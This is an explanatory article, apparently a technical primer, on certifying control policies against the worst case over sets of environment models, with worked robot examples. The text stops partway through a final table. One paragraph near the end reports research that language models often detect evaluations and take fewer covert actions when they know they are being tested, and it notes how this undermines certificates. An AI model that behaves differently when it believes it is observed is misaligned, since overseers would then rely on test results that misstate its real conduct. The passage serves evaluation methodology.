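# Certifying a policy against the worst case over a set of plausible environment models

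## What a simulation certificate promises, and what changes with a set of models

A control policy is a rule that determines an automated system's next action, such as a robot's or vehicle's, from what the system observes. Before deployment, engineers usually run a policy many times in a simulator, a program that draws random conditions (such as floor friction, obstacle position or sensor noise) and computes what happens. One complete run of the policy, simulated or real, is called a rollout. A batch of rollouts yields a certificate, which is an upper bound on the policy's failure probability that is wrong with at most a stated probability. The certificate holds only for the simulator that produced the rollouts. Distributionally robust verification extends it to a set of plausible environments, and a policy passes only if its failure probability stays within the allowed limit in the worst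 of them.

The method belongs to statistical verification. Older formal tools, such as model checking and theorem proving, examine every possible behaviour of a system and become unmanageable once the system contains learned components. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the statistical alternative as checking all but a small fraction of the behaviours. This weaker requirement makes it possible to verify much more complex systems. The bounds in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) depend only on the number of rollouts and the tolerated error rate, so a simulated hand with 20 degrees of freedom needs no more rollouts than a toy cart.

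### The certificate for one simulator

The policy stays fixed throughout, and each rollout either meets the requirement or fails it. For example, a delivery robot either reaches its goal in time without a collision or does not. The rollouts are all drawn independently from the same nominal distribution. The number of failures *k* in *n* rollouts therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. The only unknown is the failure probability *q*, which corresponds to the coin's bias.

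The exact upper bound on *q* goes back to the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, and it works by elimination. Take a candidate value of *q* and compute how probable it would be to see *k* or fewer failures if that value were true. If the answer falls below a chosen error probability δ, discard the candidate as too pessimistic to fit the data. The bound is the largest candidate that survives:

q̄ = max { q : Bin(k; n, q) ≥ δ }

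Here Bin(k; n, q) is the probability of at most *k* failures in *n* rollouts that each fail with probability *q*. Vincent and colleagues prove that the true failure probability is at most q̄ with probability at least 1 − δ, regardless of how the simulator works internally. They add that this interval cannot be improved without adding randomness to the procedure, and that several textbook intervals, including Wald's, Wilson's and Jeffreys', do not guarantee their stated confidence level.

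Suppose the delivery robot fails in 10 of 1,000 simulated rollouts, its operator tolerates failure in at most 5% of runs, and δ is 0.05. If the true failure probability were 1.7%, about one batch of 1,000 rollouts in twenty would have 10 or fewer failures, and at any higher probability such batches would be rarer. The upper bound on the failure probability is therefore about 1.7%, well below the 5% limit, so the policy passes. It would have passed with at most 38 failures.

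The example uses 5% for two different things. The limit of 5% is how often the robot may fail, and the error probability of 5% is how often the procedure, repeated on fresh batches of rollouts, may return a bound that is too low. The confidence level is one minus the error probability, here 95%. It describes the procedure, since the bound from any one batch is either right or wrong. Raising the confidence level raises the bound only slightly: the same 10 failures give a bound of 2.0% at 99% confidence and 2.4% at 99.9%.

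The person who signs off on the robot needs to know how often the test accepts a policy that should fail. If a policy's true failure probability exceeds the limit, the test passes it with probability at most δ. Vincent and colleagues checked this on a simulated four-legged walker, MuJoCo's "Ant". They took 20 randomly generated sequences of control actions, required each to succeed at least 70% of the time, and ran the test a thousand times on each, with batches of only 10 rollouts and δ set to 0.2. When a sequence's true success rate was below 70%, the test accepted it in fewer than 20% of the trials.

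Whether a policy passes can depend on which bound is used. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) includes among its baselines Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the outcomes. For 1,000 rollouts, the two-sided Hoeffding interval extends 4.3 percentage points either side of the observed rate. That puts the robot's upper limit at 5.3%, so a policy that passes comfortably under the exact bound fails.

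The guarantee also requires the policy to be fixed before the rollouts. An engineer who certifies ten candidate policies separately at 95% confidence and deploys the one with the lowest bound has partly selected for lucky rollouts. Vincent and colleagues show that the worst case arises when the candidates are equally good, and the selected bound then holds with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. They correct for this by raising the confidence of each individual bound, to about 99.5% for ten candidates, so that the selected bound still holds with 95% confidence.

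### Two errors, and only one that rollouts reduce

Everything so far assumes that the simulator reproduces the randomness the robot will meet in operation. Vincent and colleagues state this assumption openly and admit that it never holds exactly. The 1.7% applies only to the nominal distribution. If the real floor is slicker than the simulated one, the real failure probability may be 1%, 4% or 12%, and we can't determine which from the certificate.

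There are therefore two separate sources of error. Sampling error arises because 1,000 rollouts show only part of the simulator's behaviour, and model error arises because the simulator differs from the real environment. Researchers in operations research, who simulate queues and factories, have long made the same distinction. *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (2020) warns that the error from estimating a simulator's inputs can overwhelm the error of the simulation runs, and that an analyst who ignores this input error may have "unfounded confidence" in the result.

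More rollouts reduce the sampling error but not the model error, and they can even make the certificate less reliable. Vincent and colleagues derive a formula for the confidence that remains when the real failure probability is higher than the simulated one. The example below applies it to a robot that fails 1% of the time in simulation and 1.5% of the time in reality, a modest discrepancy by the standards of robotics. All the bounds have a nominal confidence of 95%.

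| Rollouts | Upper bound if exactly 1% fail | Chance that the bound covers the real 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.7% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.05% | practically 0 |

The small batch's bound covers the real value only because it is so loose. With more simulations, the bound tightens around the simulator's value and excludes the real one, so a tester with a large computing budget is almost certain to certify a number that is too low. Vincent and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between a bound's precision and its tolerance of shift, but they advise against using a looser bound as protection. It is better to include the expected discrepancy explicitly in the certificate.

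### The robust question

That calls for a change in the question. In place of the one nominal distribution, the tester names an ambiguity set: the set of environment distributions over which the certificate must hold. Write 𝒫 for this set. The worst-case failure probability is the largest failure probability under any of its members, and the policy passes if

max over P in 𝒫 of P(the policy fails) ≤ 5%.

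Strictly, the maximum should be a supremum, since no single member of the set need attain it. The policy, the requirement and the limit are unchanged. Confidence still enters, because the tester knows the nominal distribution only through a finite number of rollouts. A robust certificate has to cover both this sampling error and error in the nominal model, so it gives an upper bound, at 95% confidence, on the worst case over the whole set.

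An ambiguity set usually has infinitely many members, so a tester cannot simulate them all. In most methods, the tester samples only the nominal distribution, and a theorem converts the result into a bound for every other member. For example, *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) presents a safety filter that decides when a running system should abandon its normal policy. The filter simulates only nominal conditions but counts any rollout that comes too close to failing as a failure. This inflated failure rate bounds the failure probability across the entire set.

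Which models belong in the set depends on what the tester is willing to assert. The weakest commitment is to state, without giving a reason, that the robot will fail in reality at most a certain number of percentage points more often than in simulation. This outcome-gap set is simple to work with, but someone has to guess the quantity that the test was supposed to establish.

Other sets describe the environment itself. A probability-ratio set keeps the simulator's conditions but lets their frequencies change, so wet floors might be three times as common in the real warehouse as in the simulated one. The change is usually measured by an f-divergence, which is built from the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities. Every model in such a set gives probability zero to any condition that the simulator never draws. Transport-distance sets avoid this limitation by letting the conditions themselves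 shift. Every floor may be a little slicker than its simulated counterpart, as long as the average shift, measured by the Wasserstein distance, stays within a set limit. The tester must then know how strongly a small shift in conditions can affect the outcome.

Sometimes a tester has only a few summary figures and no distribution worth trusting. In simulation practice, an expert often supplies the range and mean of an input, and the modeller fits a triangular distribution to them, although those figures don't justify that shape. Ghosh and Lam (2015), in *Robust Analysis in Stochastic Simulation*, instead use a moment-based set, which contains all distributions with that range and mean, and compute the best and worst performance over it. The resulting interval contains the true performance whenever the expert's figures are right. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust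 Optimization*, observe that moment-based sets always include implausible distributions that a good body of data would rule out, because very different distributions can have the same mean and variance. Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, use a set containing every mixture of the nominal distribution with a small share of any other distribution.

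Most of these sets have a radius, which limits how far a member may be from the nominal distribution. At radius zero the set contains only the nominal distribution, so the result is the ordinary certificate. As the radius grows, the worst-case failure probability rises or stays the same. If the radius has no limit, the test becomes useless. In the running example, ten of the thousand rollouts failed, and a set containing every distribution over the simulator's conditions includes one that draws only the conditions from those ten. If the outcome depends only on the conditions, the worst-case failure probability is 100%, as it is for any policy that has failed even once.

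Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, say that a good set is rich enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence and small enough to exclude pathological ones. An oversized set is noticed at once because good policies fail. The simulated data don't reveal the error when the set is too small and leaves out the real environment, so the policy passes with a certificate that is mathematically correct for every model in the set but doesn't cover the real environment.

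The main objection to the whole approach, which Chen and Weng press against the robust bounds of Vincent and colleagues, is that the bound is valid only if the assumed gap between simulation and reality is right. A cautious assumption also directly widens the certificate. Chen and Weng's own method uses simulated results only to bet on the outcome of the next real rollout. Real outcomes are the only statistical evidence, so the certificate holds however bad the simulators are. In their experiments it was about half as wide as those of the competing methods. But it needs real rollouts, and Ghosh and Lam had in mind systems still at the testing stage, where there are hardly any. For a robot tested only in simulation, an explicit assumption about the gap is unavoidable, and the robust certificate at least expresses it as a number that others can dispute.

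### Origins in optimisation and in control

The mathematics comes largely from distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of operations research that chooses decisions when the probabilities are themselves uncertain. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 paper *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*, in which a merchant must order stock ahead of demand, knowing only its mean and variance. The merchant picks the order that does best under the least favourable distribution with that mean and variance. Work on sets defined by such moments grew in the 2000s, and Delage and Ye's 2010 paper is among the landmarks. Researchers then turned to sets of distributions within a given radius of a reference distribution, at first for quantities that take finitely many values. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, in an article whose journal version appeared in 2018, were among those who extended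 these sets to continuous quantities. They showed that for many loss functions the worst case over a Wasserstein set reduces to a convex optimisation problem that a computer can solve efficiently.

In that literature, the optimiser searches for the decision with the smallest worst-case expected loss. For each candidate, it must find the distribution in the set that gives the highest expected loss, which Kuhn and colleagues call nature's subproblem. Verification involves only this inner problem, because the policy is given. The loss is 1 for a failed rollout and 0 for a successful one, so the result is a worst-case failure probability, which the verifier compares with a limit. Verification is easier in that it needs no search over policies, but a loose bound does more harm. An optimiser that overestimates the worst cases can still choose the best candidate if it ranks them correctly, whereas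 a verifier who overestimates a 4% worst case as 6% would reject a sound policy if the limit were 5%.

Control engineers came to the evaluation problem separately. They usually described an uncertain component by its tolerance, a lower and an upper bound, and distrusted simulations that also needed a probability distribution. Lagoa and Barmish (2002), in *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, studied a class of distributions suggested by manufacturing, in which each component varies independently, deviations above and below the nominal value are equally likely, and large deviations are no likelier than small ones. They proved that under the worst distribution in this class, each component is either uniform over an interval around its nominal value, possibly narrower than the tolerance allows, or fixed at that value. The search for the worst case therefore only has to cover the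 interval widths, not every distribution in the class.

One of their examples is a circuit with two uncertain capacitors whose output voltage must not exceed 96.3 volts. When they drew both capacitors uniformly from their full tolerance ranges, the circuit met the specification with probability 0.69. The lowest probability over the whole class of distributions was 0.49, and the distribution that produced it confined both capacitors to a fraction of their ranges. Simulating wider variation would therefore have missed this worst case.

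## Deciding where the model may be wrong: the outcome, the environment or each step

Every simulated rollout involves several probability distributions. At the start, the simulator draws conditions such as the floor's friction, the parcel's weight and the robot's starting position. At each step, it draws the robot's next state, given the current state and the policy's action. Together these draws produce a distribution of final results, which for the delivery robot was about 1% failures and 99% successes. An ambiguity set can surround any of these distributions, and the tester has to decide which before choosing a measure of distance or a radius. An imagined adversary picks the worst member of the set, so this choice determines what the adversary can change. It also determines what the tester has to know about the real environment.

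### The final outcome

An outcome-level adversary can change only the distribution of final results. When each rollout either passes or fails, that distribution is a single number, the failure probability, and the adversary can only raise it, by at most the permitted amount. The delivery robot's certificate bounds its failure probability in simulation at 1.7%. If the tester asserts that the probability is at most 2 percentage points higher in reality, the worst case is 3.7% and the robot passes, but if the tester allows for 4 points, the worst case is 5.7% and it fails. Some tests instead give each rollout a score where lower is better, such as the delivery time. The set then surrounds the distribution of scores, and the adversary moves probability from low scores to high ones.

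The tester doesn't have to specify what causes the gap between simulation and reality, so an outcome set covers slippery floors, worn motors, simulator bugs and causes nobody has thought of, as long as their combined effect on the failure rate stays within the radius. But the radius applies to one policy doing one task. If engineers have measured the gap for a cautious policy, they can't reuse it for a faster one, which may depend on the part of the braking model that is wrong.

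A limit on the total variation distance between the simulated and real environments also limits the outcome gap. This distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. Failure is an event, so if the two environments are within 0.02 of each other by this measure, any policy's failure probability differs between them by at most 2 percentage points. The converse doesn't hold, because a policy can happen to have the same failure rate in two very different environments.

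### The conditions of each rollout

The tester can instead place the ambiguity on the conditions the simulator draws once per rollout, such as friction, mass, the starting state, or whether a pedestrian is patient or hasty. The adversary picks a different distribution for these conditions before the rollout begins and can't intervene afterwards. The circuit Lagoa and Barmish studied fits this pattern, because manufacturing fixes each capacitor's value before the circuit is switched on.

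Suppose 100 of the robot's 1,000 rollouts had wet floors, and 8 of the 10 failures occurred among them. The robot then fails on 8% of wet floors and about 0.2% of dry ones. If the adversary may triple the share of wet floors, from 10% to 30%, the failure rate rises to 2.6%. It reaches the 5% limit when 61% of floors are wet. These figures leave out sampling error, which a certificate would have to include. From this analysis, unlike from an outcome gap, the operator learns that the robot is suitable for a building where most floors are dry, and can check that condition without running the robot.

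The tester has to know which quantities vary and roughly how they are distributed, including how they vary together, since heavy parcels may be most common in the wet season. The simulator must also give correct results under the right conditions. A set of this kind therefore covers wrong frequencies and wrong averages, but not wrong equations or anything that changes during the run. If the simulator describes a floor by a single friction value, no distribution over that value can represent a dry floor with one patch of oil.

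### Every step

When model errors vary within a rollout, the ambiguity belongs in the rule that generates the next state. This rule is usually described as part of a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. The state has to contain everything relevant to the future, which for the robot might mean its position, speed and battery charge. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys the version used when the probabilities are not known exactly. This version replaces each next-state distribution with a set of distributions, and an adversary, which this literature calls nature, chooses from the set as the process runs.

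With a step-wise set, the tester needs a nominal next-state distribution and a radius for every state the policy can reach, which is far more than the other two placements require. But each real run supplies many observations of single steps. The set covers gusts of wind, oil patches, a sensor that degrades along the way and pedestrians who change direction. It also covers errors in the simulator's equations, as long as they make the next-state distribution only slightly wrong.

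To compute the worst case, the tester works backwards from the end of the rollout. Let Fₜ(s) be the largest probability of failure that the adversary can still bring about when the robot is in state *s* after *t* steps. At the final step *T*, this value is 0 if the robot is at its goal and 1 if it is anywhere else. At earlier steps it is 0 at the goal, 1 in a collision, and in all other states

Fₜ(s) = max over p in 𝒫(s) of Σ p(s′) · Fₜ₊₁(s′)

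Here 𝒫(s) is the set of next-state distributions the adversary can choose from in state *s* under the robot's policy, and the sum runs over all next states *s′*. The adversary picks the distribution that gives the most weight to the states from which failure is most likely. The value F₀ at the starting state is the worst-case failure probability for the whole rollout. If every set contains only the nominal distribution, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation, which gives the failure probability in the simulator.

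Mazumdar, Hou and Wisniewski (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes*, apply a robust recursion of this kind to a fixed policy with no deadline. They compute an upper bound on the worst-case probability that the system reaches an unsafe state before a goal state, so the certificate doesn't understate that risk. Each state-action pair has its own set of distributions, defined by Wasserstein distance, and the algorithm repeats the update until the values settle.

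### How a small error grows over a rollout

If a robot never fails in simulation but the adversary can move a probability of 0.001 to a collision at each step, the recursion becomes Fₜ = 0.001 + 0.999 · Fₜ₊₁. Over 100 steps, the worst-case failure probability is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, so the robot fails a test with a 5% limit.

A 9.5-point change in failure probability is also the most that a model error of 0.001 per step can cause over 100 steps. Suppose the simulated and real systems run side by side and share their random draws as far as possible. If their next-state distributions are always within 0.001 in total variation, the two runs diverge with probability at most 0.001 at each step. They are then still identical after 100 steps with probability at least 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%. A rollout can fail in one system and succeed in the other only if the two have diverged, so the failure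 probabilities differ by at most 9.5 percentage points.

| Total variation error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63% | practically 100% |

The delivery robot's certified 1.7% is 3.3 points below the limit of 5%, which allows an error of about 0.0003 per step over 100 steps. Confirming an error that small from data would take thousands of observed transitions from each state. In ten seconds, a controller that acts ten times a second completes 100 steps, and one that acts a hundred times a second completes 1,000. A radius per step is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also states how long a step lasts.

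The growth is this fast because the calculation treats every deviation as a collision. Real errors are mostly small displacements, which a policy that observes its own position corrects at the next step. Total variation counts a shift of one millimetre and a jump into the wall as equally large changes. Under Wasserstein distance, moving probability from the middle of a room to a distant wall uses up much more of the adversary's allowance than a small shift does, which makes this distance a natural choice for step-wise sets.

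### Rectangularity: a separate choice in every state

The recursion maximises in each state separately, which gives the true worst case only if the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in others. This assumption is called rectangularity because the set is then a product of smaller sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. Suilen and colleagues illustrate it with three uncertain probabilities. The set is rectangular if each can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, but not if a probability in one state must equal a probability in another. They also describe an intermediate case, s-rectangularity, in which the probabilities for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. The strictest form, (s,a)-rectangularity, rules out that dependence. The difference between the two forms doesn't matter for a policy that always takes the same action in a given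 state.

Many physical errors violate the rectangularity assumption. Suppose the robot has to brake on a ramp and later cross a slippery doorway. It fails on the ramp in 4% of rollouts with a heavy parcel and in the doorway in 4% with a light one, and is otherwise safe. The parcel weighs the same in both places, so the real worst case is 4%. A rectangular set lets the adversary make the parcel heavy on the ramp and light in the doorway, which raises the computed worst case to 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%. If the allowed failure rate lies between these two figures, the robot fails certification even though it meets the limit.

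Forcing the adversary to be consistent over time doesn't necessarily make the worst case less pessimistic. Suilen and colleagues distinguish a static adversary, which fixes every transition probability once, from a dynamic one, which may choose again each time the system returns to a state. They study objectives without a deadline, and for these the two are equally powerful under (s,a)-rectangularity. The excess pessimism comes from letting the adversary assume different things in different states, which a static adversary can also do. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also classifies adversaries by the information they use. Some respond to the whole history of the rollout, some only to the current state and time, and some must follow the same rule at every step.

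Without rectangularity, the computation becomes much harder. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that, in general, only s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets allow a solution by this type of recursion. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, prove that robust decision processes without rectangularity are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently. Less restrictive sets are less conservative but make the problem harder to solve, as *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) also notes. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, covers several compromises, including "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice", which limits how often the probabilities may deviate from their nominal values.

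When an error stays constant throughout a rollout, a simpler remedy is often to add the parcel's weight to the state as a component that never changes. The adversary then chooses only the initial distribution of weights, and the recursion runs as usual for each weight. The parcel now weighs the same at the ramp and the doorway, so the worst case falls back to 4%. But each quantity added this way gives the state another dimension, and in practice the number of dimensions limits these computations.

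### Two worked systems and what they cost

Control engineers call the delivery robot's requirement a reach-avoid specification. The system must enter a target region and stay inside a safe region until it does. A safety specification requires only that the system stay in the safe region for the whole horizon. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats both as a game over a fixed number of steps. At each step the controller chooses an input. The environment, knowing the state and the input, chooses a distribution for the disturbance from a Wasserstein ball, which is an ambiguity set defined by Wasserstein distance. The disturbance is then drawn at random from that distribution.

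Their recursion finds the controller with the highest guaranteed success probability, together with that probability. Verifying a fixed controller removes the search over inputs, leaving only the environment's choice. Chen and colleagues write out this version for safety specifications.

In their first example, a heater has to bring a room from about 23.7 degrees to between 24.4 and 24.6 degrees within 12 steps, without leaving the range from 23 to 26. The only state variable is the temperature, and the target is a 90% probability of success. The designer knows the distribution of the disturbance only through a few samples. Chen and colleagues repeated the design 100 times, each time with five fresh samples and a ball radius of 0.05. All 100 robust controllers reached the target under the true distribution, compared with 66 of the 100 controllers designed by treating the five samples as the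 exact distribution. With 40 samples and a smaller radius, the robust method again succeeded every time, and treating the samples as exact succeeded 86 times. They point out that the theory doesn't ensure these results, because its guarantee holds only if the ball contains the true distribution.

The recursion requires a grid over the state space, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For safety specifications, Chen and colleagues avoid the grid with a barrier certificate, a function that gives every state a score of at most 1 inside the safe region and at most 0 outside it. In their largest example, a system with four dimensions and 100 steps, the score starts at 0.96 or more. They prove that its expected value falls by at most 0.0004 per step, whichever distribution in the ball applies. The expected score is therefore at least 0.92 after 100 steps,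 and since the score never exceeds 1 in a safe state, the probability of having stayed safe is at least 92%. In 10,000 simulated runs under the true distribution, the system stayed safe 98.1% of the time. Part of the gap between these figures arises because the true distribution was not the worst one in the ball. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the game is conservative when the real disturbance has an unknown but unchanging distribution, because the game allows the distribution to change at every step. They report no run times for these examples.

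*Efficient strategy synthesis for switched stochastic systems with distributional uncertainty* (Gracia, Boskos and colleagues, 2025) addresses systems whose noise distribution is uncertain. A switched system has a finite number of modes, such as eight headings for a vehicle. At each step the controller selects a mode, and random noise then displaces the system. The noise distribution is unknown but lies within a given Wasserstein distance of a nominal one. Gracia and colleagues divide the state space into cells and calculate the probability of moving from one cell to another under the nominal noise. Each probability is a range, because the system may start anywhere within a cell. They then widen the ranges into sets that also cover every other noise distribution in the Wasserstein ball. The result is a finite robust decision process, and a robust recursion over it yields a controller with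 lower and upper bounds on its success probability from each cell.

All of Gracia and colleagues' systems have two dimensions, with 1,601 or 3,601 states after the division into cells. On a single processor thread, their algorithm took between 76 and 94 seconds to solve a vehicle problem with 40 steps, while a standard solver took more than ten hours. Problems without a deadline took up to 42 minutes. Increasing the radius made the answers much less informative. In a square with sides of length 1, raising it from 0.005 to 0.01 and then to 0.015 increased the average gap between the lower and upper bounds from 0.05 to 0.18 and then to 0.33.

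They also tried a simpler set at the smallest radius, one that gives each transition probability its own interval and ignores how the probabilities depend on each other. The computation took only 3.9 seconds, but the average gap was 0.83, which leaves the success probability almost undetermined. The adversary gains a lot from each dependence the set leaves out, as it did with the parcel.

The vehicle example uses 40 cells on each of its two axes. At the same resolution, a system with four dimensions would need about 2.6 million cells, and one with six would need about 4 billion. Methods that sample whole rollouts do not have this problem. For a robot arm or a car with many state variables, a tester will therefore usually need to place the ambiguity on the outcome or on the conditions of each rollout. A step-wise analysis is realistic for small systems, or for a simplified model of one dangerous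 manoeuvre.

### Events that the simulator cannot represent

A set around the simulator contains different distributions over the simulator's own variables. If the warehouse simulator has no forklifts, no member of a set over its conditions has them, however large the radius. Even transport-distance sets can vary only the conditions that the simulator represents. Many methods also limit the values these variables can take. For example, Chen and colleagues require every disturbance distribution to lie within a fixed bounded region, so in the heating example a disturbance of more than 0.12 degrees is impossible by assumption.

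A step-wise set may cover some events that the simulator leaves out. A forklift that blocks the aisle or pushes the robot sideways changes the robot's next position, and the set may allow for that change. An outcome set covers such events only if the tester has included them in the assumed gap. In both cases somebody has to estimate how often forklifts appear and what they do, and the simulated rollouts contain no information about either.

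A certificate can also miss how a policy will act in reality if the policy behaves differently during a test. The theorems behind robust certificates treat the policy as fixed, so that the same observations lead to the same actions in simulation and in reality. But a learned policy could pick up on features that give the simulator away, such as unnaturally clean sensor readings, and act differently when they are missing. The adversary varies friction, weight or noise but leaves these features in every model in the set, so the certificate covers only the policy's behaviour under test. To cover the change in behaviour, some models in the set would have to lack these features, and a tester who knew what the features were could simply remove them from the simulator.

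Language models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.92 for a human baseline. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models took fewer covert actions when made more aware that they were being evaluated, and more when made less aware. For a system that behaves better when it recognises a test, the failure rate from a recognisable test would be too low, and widening the set of simulated environments would not correct it.

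## Computing the worst case from a bound on outcome gaps or probability ratios

When the ambiguity lies in the outcome or in the conditions of each rollout, a tester can compute the worst case with a pocket calculator. Under a pass/fail requirement, every rollout is either a failure or a success, so the adversary gains only by moving probability from successes to failures. The amount it can move depends only on the radius and the failure probability *p* in the simulator, not on any other details of the robot, its policy or the simulator.

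### From a whole environment to two outcomes

An f-divergence applies a convex function *f*, with f(1) = 0, to the ratio of the probabilities that two distributions give to the same condition, and averages the result over the nominal distribution. The function f(z) = ½|z − 1| yields the total variation distance, f(z) = z ln z the KL divergence, and f(z) = (z − 1)² the chi-squared divergence. Suppose failure and success are the only things to compare, with probabilities *q* and 1 − *q* in a member of the set and *p* and 1 − *p* in the simulator. The average then has just two terms:

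d(q, p) = p · f(q/p) + (1 − p) · f((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Grouping conditions together never increases an f-divergence, a result called the data-processing inequality. For example, if the KL divergence between two warehouses' joint distributions of floors, parcels and starting positions is 0.01, the divergence between their pass/fail distributions is at most 0.01. Every member of the ambiguity set therefore has a failure probability *q* for which d(q, p) is at most the radius. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) uses the same inequality to turn a bound on the shift in whole trajectories into a bound on the shift in any score computed from them.

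The largest such *q* is the exact worst case, because some member of the set reaches it. Multiplying the probability of every condition in which the robot fails by q/p, and that of every other condition by (1 − q)/(1 − p), gives such a member. Its failure probability is *q*, and its divergence from the simulator is exactly d(q, p) because the probability ratio takes only these two values. This construction assumes that the conditions alone determine the outcome. If chance during the rollout also matters, the true worst case may be lower than *q*, but *q* is still a valid bound.

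The tester doesn't know the simulator's failure probability *p*, only a 95% upper bound on it, which is 1.69% for the delivery robot. Using this bound in place of *p* doesn't lower the confidence, because the worst case never falls as *p* rises. Suppose the true *p* is 1% and the radius allows some *q* above 1.69%. Since 1.69% lies between *p* and *q*, the divergence of *q* from 1.69% is smaller than from 1%, so the radius also allows *q* when the calculation starts from 1.69%. The robust certificate is therefore correct whenever the ordinary one is, and both hold with 95% confidence.

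The set has to surround the simulator's distribution, not the 1,000 rollouts drawn from it. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) explain in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* that, under their distance measure, every continuous distribution is as far as possible from a finite sample, because the sample is discrete. A set around the rollouts would therefore usually exclude the simulator's distribution.

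### The delivery robot's worst case

For total variation, the condition d(q, p) ≤ radius becomes |q − p| ≤ radius. With a radius of 0.02, the robot's worst case is 1.69% plus 2 percentage points, or 3.7%, the same as for an assumed outcome gap of 2 points.

For KL, the worst case solves

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = radius

This equation has no closed-form solution, but its left side increases as *q* rises above *p*, so bisection can find *q*. With *p* at 1.69%, the left side is 0.004 when *q* is 3% and 0.012 when *q* is 4%. For a radius of 0.01, *q* is therefore between 3% and 4%, and a few more steps give 3.8%.

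The chi-squared condition is (q − p)² / (p(1 − p)) ≤ radius, which leads to

q = p + √(radius · p(1 − p))

A radius of 0.02 gives 3.5%. This is close to the KL result because the chi-squared divergence is about twice the KL divergence for small shifts.

In the bounded-ratio set, no condition may be more than *B* times as likely as in the simulator, so the failure probability is at most *B* times *p*. With *B* equal to 2, the worst case is 3.4%.

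Weber and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. They treat the square roots of the two distributions as vectors of length 1 and derive the worst case from the angle between them. For a pass/fail requirement and a radius ρ, with s = ρ²(2 − ρ²), their bound becomes

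q = p + (1 − 2p)s + 2√(p(1 − p) · s(1 − s))

Here the bound equals the exact worst case. A radius of 0.05 gives a worst case of 4.0%, so the robot passes the 5% test under all five measures.

The policy would fail certification if the tester first converted the KL radius into a total variation radius. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), so a KL radius of 0.01 implies a total variation radius of at most 0.071. Adding 7.1 points to 1.69% gives 8.8%, more than twice the exact KL answer of 3.8%. The bound is loose here because Pinsker's inequality must hold for every event, including those with a probability near one half, where a KL divergence of 0.01 allows a shift from 50% to 57%. For an event as rare as the robot's failures, the same divergence allows a shift of only about 2 points.

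Other conversions can lose even more. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) places KL, Hellinger, chi-squared and the bounded ratio (but not total variation) in one family, the Rényi divergences, ordered by how heavily they penalise large ratios. This ordering implies that if the ratio is at most 2, the KL divergence is at most ln 2, or 0.69. A tester who replaced the ratio limit with this KL radius would certify a worst case of 32% instead of 3.4%.

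KL also depends on the order of its arguments, and Kuhn and colleagues note that the two orders define different ambiguity sets. The calculation above puts the simulator second. Putting it first gives the likelihood set, which raises the robot's worst case from 3.8% to 4.2% at the same radius. Kuhn and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Lam that a likelihood set around N samples, with a radius shrinking in proportion to 1/N, gives the least conservative confidence bound in the limit of many samples. That result concerns sampling error and doesn't show which order describes the gap between a simulator and a warehouse.

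The order also affects whether the set can include conditions that the simulator could represent but never draws, such as a frozen floor. Under KL with the simulator second, chi-squared or a bounded ratio, any probability of a frozen floor makes the divergence infinite, so every member of the set excludes it. Total variation, Hellinger distance and reversed KL stay finite. A total variation set of radius 0.02 includes a warehouse where 2% of the floors are frozen, even if the robot fails on all of them. Some authors exclude such conditions by definition. Zhao and colleagues, for example, require the real distribution to give zero probability to whatever the simulator never produces.

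### How large a radius a known shift requires

The five results are close only because the radii were chosen to be similar. A fairer comparison gives each set the smallest radius that includes the same realistic shift. In the earlier wet-floor example, the robot fails in 1% of simulated rollouts, and increasing the share of wet floors from 10% to 30% would raise the failure rate to 2.6%. Like that example, the table leaves out sampling error.

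| Measure | Smallest radius that includes the wetter warehouse | Worst case at that radius |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 21% |
| Hellinger | 0.18 | 12% |
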